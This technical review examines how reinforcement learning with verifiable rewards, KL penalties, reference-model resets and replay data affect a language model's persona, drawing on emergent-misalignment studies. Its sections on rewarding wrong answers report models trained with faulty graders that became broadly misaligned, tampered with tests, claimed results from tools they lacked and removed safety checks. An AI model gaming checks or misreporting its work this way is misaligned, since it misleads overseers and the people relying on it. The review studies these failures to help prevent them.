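The χ² divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If each path always succeeds or always fails, and the reference model succeeds with probability p, the divergence approaches 1/p − 1 at small β. For a problem that the reference model solves 80% of the time, the bound allows safety to change by up to 50 percentage points. If the reference model solves the problem 50% of the time or less, as is often the case for problems worth training on, the bound allows any change.

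Both results also apply to one prompt at a time, so they guarantee nothing about prompts that the mathematics training doesn't include, such as requests for help with a crime. The experiments are much better evidence than the bound.

### Why other studies find erosion

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites several studies reporting that models follow instructions less faithfully after training that emphasises long reasoning or only verifiable outcomes. Other studies it cites find that attackers can jailbreak leading reasoning models at high rates and succeed more often with more attempts. Longer reasoning traces also leak more private information.

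Much of this evidence comes from released models that differ in data, safety training and response length, so it can't isolate the effect of a missing KL penalty. Some of the added risk can arise without any change in character. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of visible reasoning has more chances to reveal a confidential prompt than one that writes a single paragraph, even if both have the same values.

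The studies that find little damage share some favourable conditions. They use small models, reward correct answers with a reliable checker, and train briefly by the standards of commercial reasoning models. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early. Their main conclusion is based on averages, and their table shows erosion in the instruction-tuned models on one benchmark. So the two groups of studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Short training that rewards correct answers seems to do little harm on average, while the released models had other training that could have weakened their safeguards.

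### Rewarding wrong answers

The reward can matter more than any of these conditions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate responses about code, health, law and car maintenance. The models became more misaligned as training went on, even on unrelated questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Models rewarded for accurate answers on the same topics did not.

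A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. In comparable supervised experiments on GPT-4o, safety training made no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model generates its own training data. This explanation fits the mixture picture, in which reinforcement learning can amplify only the characters that the model samples, and safety training makes the bad ones rarer.

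The evidence about personas in these runs comes from the models' written reasoning. The original o3-mini's reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training on wrong answers, the models' reasoning sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

Wang and colleagues measured persona features inside a different model, GPT-4o, after supervised fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it largely stopped the misaligned models from giving them.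 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, and that misaligned training weakens features tied to the assistant's identity.

The damage was easy to reverse, at least in GPT-4o. A version misaligned by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code returned to 0.1% misaligned answers after about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found that a similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments depended largely on differences in response length between the good and bad examples. With the lengths equalised, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

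Wang and colleagues report no KL coefficient for their o3-mini runs, and they vary the grader rather than the penalty. In another comparison, closer to ordinary reasoning training, they trained two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on real programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader that overlooked tampering with the tests was trying to cheat about 80% of the time by the end, while the copy trained with a strict grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its task.

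That is the best evidence here that verifiable rewards can alter character, and the cause was a faulty verifier. A better verifier prevented the change, and a strong enough KL penalty might have slowed it if cheating was rare at the start.

### How to measure persona change

Most of these results depend on a judge, usually another language model, that scores answers to open-ended questions. The cut-off for misalignment strongly affects the result. Kaczér and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so a model whose alignment scores all fell from 90 to 40 would show no misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual score doesn't separate malice from a general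 loss of ability. Cho and colleagues' two automatic graders gave conflicting results for the code-trained model on BeaverTails. One found slightly more harmful answers than before training, while the other gave a lower average harm score.

Questionnaires don't need a judge, because the researcher can read the probability that a model gives to each answer. But they cover only the traits in the questions, and they measure what a model endorses rather than how it acts. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that a stable Dark Triad score doesn't show that a model's overall alignment is intact. Scores on most of the other tests they ran, including ones for toxicity and truthfulness, stayed flat while the Dark Triad score rose, so a researcher who had used only those tests would have seen no drift. None of these tests would detect that a tutor had become less patient.

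In role-play tests, which Oh and colleagues use to evaluate PerMix-RLVR, a model must stay in an assigned character. These tests measure the range of characters a model can enact. This range can change separately from the character it enacts by default. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes separating the two by training a model on harmful data while preserving its questionnaire answers in a set of assigned personas, then checking whether the Assistant still becomes worse.

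Measuring a model's activations can reveal changes that its answers don't yet show. When Wang and colleagues mixed incorrect examples into correct training data, the toxic persona feature rose with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. But they found the feature by starting from a misbehaviour they already knew about. They also caution that longer training may change a model's internal representations so much that a standard autoencoder no longer fits, which would be a problem for the long reasoning runs at issue here.

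Elcock and colleagues used a simpler method. Before and after training, they averaged the model's activations over examples that display a trait such as sycophancy and over examples that don't, and measured the distance between the two averages. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.95. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so the distance alone doesn't show whether the behaviour got better or worse.

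The distance can also miss a change of persona. If training adds the same vector to every activation, both averages move together and the distance stays the same. Yet Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious by adding one vector to every activation. A researcher would need to track the positions of the averages as well as the distance between them, and even then a direction may partly reflect style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that earlier work on activations found persona and style entangled. Reasoning training changes style a great deal, so a model that has only learned to write longer, drier solutions could look as if its character had changed.

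## Theory and long training runs: resetting the reference model

In a long run, developers can keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, instead of using a fixed reference or no penalty. These resets have helped in some long runs, and there is now some theory about why. They look much weaker as a way of holding a model to a persona, because each new reference includes whatever has changed so far.

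### The procedure and its history

1. Train for a while with a KL penalty toward the reference, which at first is the starting model.
2. Copy the current policy into the reference.
3. In some recipes, also restart the optimiser, which otherwise carries over running averages of past gradients.
4. Continue training, and go back to step 2 when the next reset is due.

Just after a reset the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero and starts to grow again from there.

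Recipes differ mainly in when they reset the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* reset it when retraining the reward model, as Huang and colleagues point out. This timing makes sense if the penalty is meant to keep the policy near text that the reward model scores accurately, since a reward model retrained on recent samples is accurate around the recent policy. Huang and colleagues also list DeepSeek-R1 among the recipes with periodic resets, and they cite EMA Policy Gradient (2026), in which the reference is a moving average of the policy's weights and so follows the policy with a lag. Moonshot's penalty toward the previous policy is the extreme case, equivalent to a reset at every batch.

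Reference resets also appeared outside reasoning models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a policy directly to choices between pairs of responses while comparing it with a reference, and Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) adds resets of that reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses TR-DPO as a baseline. Noukhovitch had earlier co-written Elastic Reset (2023), which periodically sets the policy back to a moving average of its own weights, then restarts that average from the starting model. This keeps pulling the policy back toward the starting model, whereas a reference reset moves the reference away from it.

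### NVIDIA's prolonged training

ProRL (2025), from a team at NVIDIA, applied resets of the reference model to long reasoning runs, and *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a full recipe. The recipe starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, and trains it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

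NVIDIA kept a KL penalty, with β at only 0.0001. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the usual case for dropping the penalty applies to base models, whereas NVIDIA started with a model that could already write coherent reasoning. In a separate test, a model trained using GRPO without a penalty quickly lost entropy, as its next-token probabilities became concentrated on a few choices. Adding the penalty at β = 0.0001 reduced this loss of entropy, as did raising the upper clipping limit, a method ByteDance uses in *DAPO*. The final recipe uses both.

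The stated reason for resets is that the KL term can come to dominate the loss during training, shrinking the policy's updates. This is surprising at such a small β, since a response would have to be 1,000 nats from the reference for the penalty to lower the objective by 0.1. GRPO's k3 estimator may explain it. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it one in a million, k3 is about 100,000, which adds 10 to the loss at that token after multiplying by β. Such tokens are rare, but a batch can contain millions of tokens. It's also possible that the KL term only looked dominant. Advantages average to zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero at the first update on each batch, and the KL term can make up most of the logged loss without influencing the updates much.

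NVIDIA reset the reference and the optimiser together when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The training had eight stages:

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four task types, 8,000-token limit | Improvement, then instability |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores kept improving |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly lengthened as the model repeated its answers |
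| 4–5 | Penalised responses that didn't end properly | Gains levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 samples per question, up from 16; two resets | Scores rose again |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit, back to 16 samples | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The whole run took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or about three weeks. *Scaling Up RL* describes the recipe as stable over hundreds of thousands of steps, but even 200,000 steps in that time would mean one every nine seconds, so these can hardly be full rounds of sampling and updating.

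The abstract reports gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, and the introduction adds 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction following. The results section instead gives 15.7% in mathematics, 25.9% in science and 22.0% in instruction following. The puzzle figure overstates the improvement in reasoning, because the starting model usually formatted its answers incorrectly and so failed even simple arithmetic tasks.

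It is hard to say how much of this came from the resets. The best evidence is the step from Run 1 to Run 2. When NVIDIA extended Run 1, the model's score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell sharply. After a reset with the same data and settings, the scores improved again. But the reset restarted the optimiser as well as replacing the reference model. Restarting the optimiser alone might have been enough, since its running averages would have included gradients from the unstable period. The later resets coincided with other changes, such as more samples per question.

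### Many rounds at β equal one round at β/k

There is a simple formula for what resets do if every round reaches its exact optimum. In each round the optimum is the latest reference tilted by exp(r/β). Two rounds therefore give

$$\pi_2(y)\propto\pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

and k rounds give

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

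The normalising constants don't depend on the response, so they drop out. The last expression is also the optimum of a single round from the original reference with penalty weight β/k. In this idealised setting, training for five rounds, with four resets, has the same effect as dividing β by five.

Take the problem that the reference model solves 20% of the time, with β = 0.5:

| Round | Success rate | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) | Equivalent β |
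|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 93.2% | 0.23 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99.0% | 0.04 | 1.54 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 99.87% | 0.006 | 1.60 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 0.0008 | 1.61 | 0.1 |

The divergences from the latest reference add up to 0.75 nats, less than half the final distance from the original model. A developer who watches only the logged KL in a run with resets will underestimate how far the model has moved.

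The formula predicts that resets would have almost no effect in NVIDIA's run. Four rounds at β = 0.0001 are equivalent to one at 0.000025, and both values are far too small for the penalty to change the optimum noticeably. If the resets helped, it was by changing how training proceeded, which the formula leaves out.

### Resets against a lower β

If the formula described real training, a smaller β would have the same effect as resets. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and had the policy optimise a smaller reward model trained on the gold model's preferences.

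They reset the reference every 200 steps. On Pythia 1B, a small open model, they compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run without resets at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two runs scored about the same on the smaller reward model, roughly as the formula predicts. (Six rounds at 0.3 are strictly equivalent to 0.05 rather than 0.06, but the difference is small.) On the gold model, the run with resets scored much higher. Two policies at the same optimum would have the same gold score, so at least one of the runs was not at that optimum. Resets also did better than every fixed β they tried on this model.

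Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i, which has the same optimum as resetting the reference every round. This schedule beat a constant β but not the resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while a weaker pull toward the original model doesn't.

Their broader explanation is that long training moves the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. If two nearly identical summaries get very different scores, the reward model is probably wrong about one of them, and a policy that exploits such an error is on a sharp peak. Training for long enough after the reward has levelled off tends to move the policy to a flatter region. In their runs, the gradient became large just after each reset, then shrank later in the round along with the sharpness of the peak and the reward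 model's error, so the next round started from a policy on which the reward model was more accurate. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so it is only an analogy for text, but the measurements fit it.

The formula may also have failed because Ackermann and colleagues put the KL penalty in the loss, where the gradient of GRPO's k3 estimator becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference. Resets would therefore make the penalty itself more accurate. On the problem with a 20% success rate, k3 in the loss would leave about 3% of answers wrong after one round at β = 0.04, but only about 0.01% after five rounds at 0.2. But this effect can't be the whole explanation, because it would also raise the score on the smaller reward model, and the two runs scored about the same there.

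The benefit varied a lot between models. The table gives the share of test posts on which the gold model ranked the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
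| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model helped GRPO greatly on three models but not on the fourth. It made little difference to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

Results were mixed on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Resets raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for a model with half a billion parameters, but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% at 1.5 billion and from 52.8% to 49.2% at 3 billion. Some of these runs lasted at most 500 steps, long enough for only two resets at the usual interval. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL term, beat both methods at all three sizes. That may be a good way to limit reward hacking, but it has no reference model to represent an earlier persona.

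### Coverage collapse with a fixed reference

Huang and colleagues give a reason for resets that applies even when the reward is perfectly accurate. They score a policy's coverage as

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^{*}_x\,|\,x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^{*}_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward. This is the expected number of samples needed to get one of them, so lower is better.

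They prove that REINFORCE, which is plain gradient ascent on expected reward and the basis of PPO and GRPO, can ruin a model's coverage while its reward goes up. Let ε be the shortfall in reward that a developer will accept. Their example has a single prompt and three sorts of response:

| Response | Reward | Base model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
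| At least 1/ε worthless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The base model's coverage score is 6, which is good. Each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the gradients are exact, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can cause the failure. Without a penalty, each update changes a response's logit in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The runner-up starts out twice as likely as the best response and is almost as good, so its logit rises about twice as fast. As it takes over from the worthless responses, the average reward climbs and the best response becomes rarer. Soon the best response has a tiny probability and is barely better than average, so its own updates almost vanish.

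For the policy to get within ε of the best reward and stay there, its coverage score must first exceed $\tfrac17 e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, and the number of steps grows at least as fast. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this. The final policy can be accurate enough only if β is at most about 2.2ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best response has become extremely rare.

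The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds. With ε at 0.01 and the largest learning rate it covers, the guaranteed minimum is about one step. With ε at 0.0001 it is about 57 billion steps, but the runner-up is then worth 0.9997, so a policy stuck on it is already nearly perfect. A simulation in the same paper is more informative. There the runner-up is worth 0.8 and the base model gives the best response one time in 16:

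| Reference | β | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

The fixed β here is close to the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so the slowdown doesn't depend on an unusual setting.

The collapse depends on graded rewards. If the reward is 0 or 1, every correct response is a best response. The update rule above then raises the logits of all correct responses and lowers those of all wrong ones, so in this setting the chance of success can only rise. *Scaling Up RL* used graded rewards for code and puzzles, where the collapse could in principle occur. In a real network, shared parameters might cause something similar even with pass/fail rewards, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

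### How resets preserve coverage

When the reference moves, β can be large, because no single round has to do much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, the exact optimum of one round changes no response's probability by more than a factor of 2.7. Every exact round makes the best responses at least as likely as before, and after k rounds the shortfall in reward is at most

$$\frac{\beta\ln C_{\text{base}}}{k}$$

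With a base score of 6 and β = 1, 180 rounds are enough to guarantee a shortfall below 0.01.

Real rounds stop short of their optimum, and these errors can build up. The main theorem about resets therefore requires each of the T rounds to end within

$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\ln(eT)}$$

nats of its exact optimum. The proof idea is that tilting never makes a best response less likely, so only the errors can do so, and this limit keeps their combined effect small. On most prompts, every policy along the way then produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did. "Most" means at least 79% of prompts for a run of 100 rounds.

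The limit is very strict, at about 0.000008 nats for ten rounds and a base score of 6. Huang and colleagues observe that common recipes take only one to four gradient steps in each inner loop, which seem unlikely to get that close. For their guarantees on the number of gradient steps, they also assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and that the reward is linear in those features. They treat a whole response as one choice, although a model writes it token by token.

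Under these assumptions they prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets learn efficiently from a base model with good coverage. They extend the result to Moonshot's method by rearranging the tilting formula:

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=r(y)-\beta\ln Z$$

An algorithm can therefore fit the log ratio on the left to the rewards by least squares. Moonshot replaces the unknown β ln Z with the average reward. This biases the fit, but a stronger penalty keeps the bias small. Online versions of DPO also fit log ratios, but they keep the original model as the reference, so they risk the same coverage collapse. It is still unknown whether clipping alone could protect coverage.

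Under this theory, the penalty should be strong and the resets frequent. Ackermann and colleagues came fairly close, with β between 0.2 and 0.5 in their runs with resets. NVIDIA's β of 0.0001 is thousands of times smaller, so its results are poor evidence for the theory even if its resets worked.

### What a reset does to a persona

Suppose a model has become curter since training began. The next reset makes that curtness part of the reference, and the penalty then opposes a return to the model's old warmth. So with resets, the penalty limits how fast a persona can change within a round, but not how far it can change over the whole run. This is an inference from the objective. *Scaling Up RL*, Huang and colleagues, and Ackermann and colleagues measure accuracy, reward and coverage, but not character.

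The β/k formula suggests that the damage would be limited in ideal conditions. With a pass/fail reward and the same prompts throughout, the model would move at most to the original reference conditioned on success, however many exact rounds were run. In the earlier example with three personas, the friendly tutor would fall from 70% of the weight to no lower than 52%. Equally rewarded responses would keep their original proportions through every reset.

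But real training also changes the model in ways the reward doesn't incentivise, and a reset makes those changes permanent unless something else reverses them. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are warm and 5% are curt, and in each round a side effect of training lowers the odds of a warm answer by 30%. After ten rounds, only 35% of answers are warm. No single round moves the model more than 0.016 nats from its latest reference, so at β = 0.3 the penalty never exceeds 0.005. Measured from the original model, the change is 1.32 nats. A fixed reference would penalise it by 0.40, which might not prevent the drift but would at least push against it.

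Resetting the reference also compounds small biases in a learned reward. If a reward model scores flattering answers 0.01 higher than frank ones, one exact round at β = 0.3 raises the odds of flattery by about 3%, and 100 rounds raise them 28-fold. With a fixed reference, the increase would stay at about 3% however long training continued.

NVIDIA resets the reference model after a spike in KL divergence or a fall in validation scores, which may be when the model's character has changed most. The reset returns the logged KL to zero, removing one of the few signs of that change. A developer could avoid this by keeping the original model for measurement, which would take little compute if it ran only on a sample of prompts at each reset. The sample should include ordinary conversations, because KL measured only on mathematics prompts could miss the change even against the original model. A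 developer could also keep the original model as a permanent reference for conversations and reset only the reference for mathematics and code.

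## Intervention experiments: replaying supervised data and distilling from an earlier checkpoint

A KL penalty computed only on mathematics problems may do little to preserve the model's behavior in ordinary conversation. Two other techniques let a developer choose the prompts on which to preserve it. Replay continues supervised training on chosen examples during reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation, usually run afterwards, trains the model to match an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of itself) on responses that the current model writes. Both look promising, but hardly any of the published tests measured character after reinforcement learning.

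### Replay as an added log-likelihood term

Replay adds one term to the reinforcement-learning objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ln\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset the developer has chosen and γ is its weight. The term raises the probability of each recorded response y, exactly as supervised fine-tuning does, and needs no reference model in memory.

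Its main advantage is the choice of prompts. In the earlier example of the two tutors, replacing the kind one with the cold one lowered the objective by only 0.00016, because the penalty covered only mathematics. Suppose that $\mathcal{D}$ contains conversations with upset students, and that 95% of the recorded replies offer comfort. The same replacement then lowers the average log-likelihood by 2.65. With γ at 0.04, the objective falls by 0.106, more than 600 times the earlier drop. A KL penalty computed on those conversations would penalize the change just as strongly, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

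Even on the same prompts, the KL penalty trains the model to match the reference model's distribution over replies, while replay trains it to produce the replies in the dataset, whoever wrote them. If skilled people wrote those replies, replay can teach a better manner than the reference model had. It can also narrow the model's range, since with one reply per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that reply every time.

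If the recorded replies are samples from the reference model, the replay term equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the reference to the policy. This is the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so it discourages different changes. Suppose the reference model answers an upset student gently 80% of the time and practically 20% of the time, and is hostile once in a million replies:

| Change in the policy | Rise in KL penalty (nats) | Rise in replay loss (nats) |
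|---|---|---|
| Practical replies fall from 20% to 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Hostile replies rise to 5% | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Replay is better than the KL penalty at preserving old habits but worse at preventing rare new ones. A developer worried about both problems might reasonably use both methods.

### InstructGPT and Kimi K2

OpenAI used a version of replay in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. According to Lambert, it added

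$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\ln\pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

to the objective, where x is a piece of pretraining text. The purpose was to repair losses on public language-processing benchmarks. Such benchmarks look quite different from the requests in RLHF training, so a term that acts on other text is a natural remedy.

Pretraining text is a poor anchor for the Assistant persona in particular. Many people wrote it, so replaying it reinforces the base model's whole range of characters. This may do no harm if the model keeps raw documents and chats separate, but the text still gives the model no examples of how the Assistant should treat a user.

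*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of hand-selected, high-quality samples that Moonshot added to reinforcement learning through an auxiliary loss like InstructGPT's. Moonshot wanted to prevent the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in the reinforcement-learning mix. Moonshot reports that the loss substantially improved generalisation across domains, but the description doesn't include the loss's weight or a comparison run without it.

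Kimi K2's only penalty pulled the model toward its previous policy, which itself changed during training, so the replay data was the one part of the described algorithm that stayed the same throughout the run. If the samples included ordinary conversations, they could have helped keep the model's manner steady, but Moonshot doesn't specify what they contained.

It is unclear how long Moonshot kept using this loss. The reinforcement-learning objective in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* has no replay term, but that isn't conclusive, because the formula for Kimi K2 also omits it and its report describes the loss separately. Lambert lists InstructGPT's term among regularisers that, he says, developers mostly added to stabilise one setup and dropped in the next generation of models.

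Z.ai used supervised examples in a related way during the general reinforcement learning described in *GLM-5*. It showed the model expert-written responses as anchors for style, because training only on model-written responses tended to make the prose verbose and formulaic.

### Replay against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues also ran the fullest comparison between added data and a KL penalty in their emergent-misalignment experiments. They trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 5,400 harmful examples per run, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers to general questions.

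Kaczér and colleagues added examples of helpful answers to harmless requests from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and spread them evenly through the harmful training data. The loss is the same as in true replay, but Qwen's developers may never have trained on these examples. Most results use 5% extra data, or about 270 examples.

They first drew the examples at random and then tried choosing the most useful ones. For a question q with an answer a of T tokens, the loss of a model θ is

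$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=-\frac{1}{T}\ln P_\theta(a|q)$$

They computed this for the original model and for several models that they had deliberately misaligned, averaged the losses of the misaligned ones, and ranked each example by

$$s=\frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{misaligned}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. If an answer has a loss of 0.8 under the original model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that the original model finds natural and a misaligned model finds unlikely. In persona terms, such an answer is strong evidence about who is speaking. To imitate a defender who has never seen the new data, they always used models misaligned on other subjects. So the examples that protected against insecure code came from a comparison with models trained on bad legal,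 medical and security advice.

Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and adding them made the models less coherent on general questions. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Selected" means refusals were removed.

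| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 4.42 | 1.48 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

On the medical data, the penalty and the selected examples protected the model almost equally well. But the penalty also reduced how well the model learned the narrow task, cutting bad answers to medical questions by nearly a third, while with selected examples they stayed at 52.4%. This favours the selected examples for a developer of reasoning models, who wants the model to learn the narrow task.

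The penalty's weight, λ, explains part of this. On the medical data, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.03 preserved the narrow habit completely but let broad misalignment rise to 10.3%. On insecure code, the same reduction left broad misalignment at 0.54% and preserved nearly all of the narrow habit. The penalty could therefore do about as well as selected data on some tasks, but the right weight varied by task.

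The penalty kept the model clearly more coherent than the selected examples did. Between 0.5% and 2.3% of the penalised models' general answers were incoherent, compared with 10.6% to 15.0% with selected examples. The model was incoherent 1.1% of the time before any fine-tuning, so the selected examples removed most of the malice but did not restore the model's original behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the fine-tuning data rather than the added examples. Consistent with this, the undefended models were incoherent more often, at 11.2% to 22.7%.

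### Using the original model's own answers

The 32-billion-parameter results make the KL penalty look better. With selected examples at 5%, it did worse than the penalty on the code data and clearly worse on the medical and security data. For that model, Kaczér and colleagues also tried a different kind of added data, in which the original model wrote new answers to randomly chosen WildGuardMix prompts. Here are the results on medical advice, in percent:

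| Defence | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers | Misaligned medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.42 | 5.42 | 64.33 |
| KL penalty | 2.50 | 0.00 | 37.67 |
| Selected examples, 5% | 7.89 | 7.94 | 59.20 |
| Selected examples, 20% | 1.17 | 8.35 | 58.80 |
| Original model's answers, 5% | 11.38 | 4.25 | 62.73 |
| Original model's answers, 20% | 2.25 | 0.40 | 61.96 |

The last row is the most encouraging result for preserving a persona. It nearly matches the KL penalty on both general measures and leaves the narrow habit almost unchanged. This makes sense, because the original model's answers show its manner as well as its values, whereas answers from a public dataset show someone else's.

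The result may not be robust. Each number comes from a single training run, and the 7-billion-parameter model didn't show the same benefit. With 20% of its own earlier answers, it still gave misaligned answers 4.9% of the time and incoherent ones 12.7% of the time. (In the paper's main table for that model, the row for this method matches the appendix figures for 20% added data, although the stated setting is 5%.)

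The added examples covered general requests, but the KL penalty covered only the harmful training data. The experiment therefore also can't separate the benefit of choosing better prompts from the benefit of using log-likelihood.

### What each method does to new learning

A defence that stops a model from learning isn't much use, so Kaczér and colleagues also trained on two harmless tasks. The first was arithmetic with redefined symbols. In its first altered version, plus and times swap meanings, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Later versions redefine more symbols. The second task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

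| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | KL penalty | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Plus and times swapped | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| All four symbols redefined | 0.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Faroese questions | 0.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.3% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the redefined symbols, but it learned Faroese question answering slightly better than it did without the penalty. One likely reason is that the Faroese answers are copied from the passage, and the original model already gives copied text a reasonable probability, while it gives almost none to statements that use the redefined symbols, such as 4 + 2 = 8.

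Even so, a complete failure is surprising at λ = 0.1. If the original model gave the redefined answer a probability of one in a million, balancing the supervised loss against the penalty at that token would still make the trained model give that answer about 69% of the time. The optimisation may have stalled, or the code may have scaled the penalty more strongly than the formula does. This penalty blocked learning, but others of the same nominal strength might not.

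The small GRPO test on grade-school mathematics, with 1,000 training problems, also included stronger penalties and added data. The runs with added data alternated reinforcement-learning batches with supervised batches from WildGuardMix. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on held-out problems over three random seeds.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 ± 1.7% |
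| GRPO, β = 0 | 90.7 ± 2.9% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 87.7 ± 0.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.3 | 78.3 ± 2.9% |
| GRPO, β = 1 | 61.3 ± 2.4% |
| GRPO, 1% added data | 93.0 ± 0.8% |
| GRPO, 5% added data | 91.3 ± 3.4% |
| GRPO, 20% added data | 93.7 ± 1.7% |
| GRPO, 25% added data | 88.7 ± 2.1% |
| GRPO, 50% added data | 92.7 ± 1.2% |

A strong KL penalty clearly slowed learning. The added data didn't, but the results don't show that it helped, because accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data and the figures appear to come from only 100 test problems (another passage in the paper gives 1,319). With 100 problems, a single measurement near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

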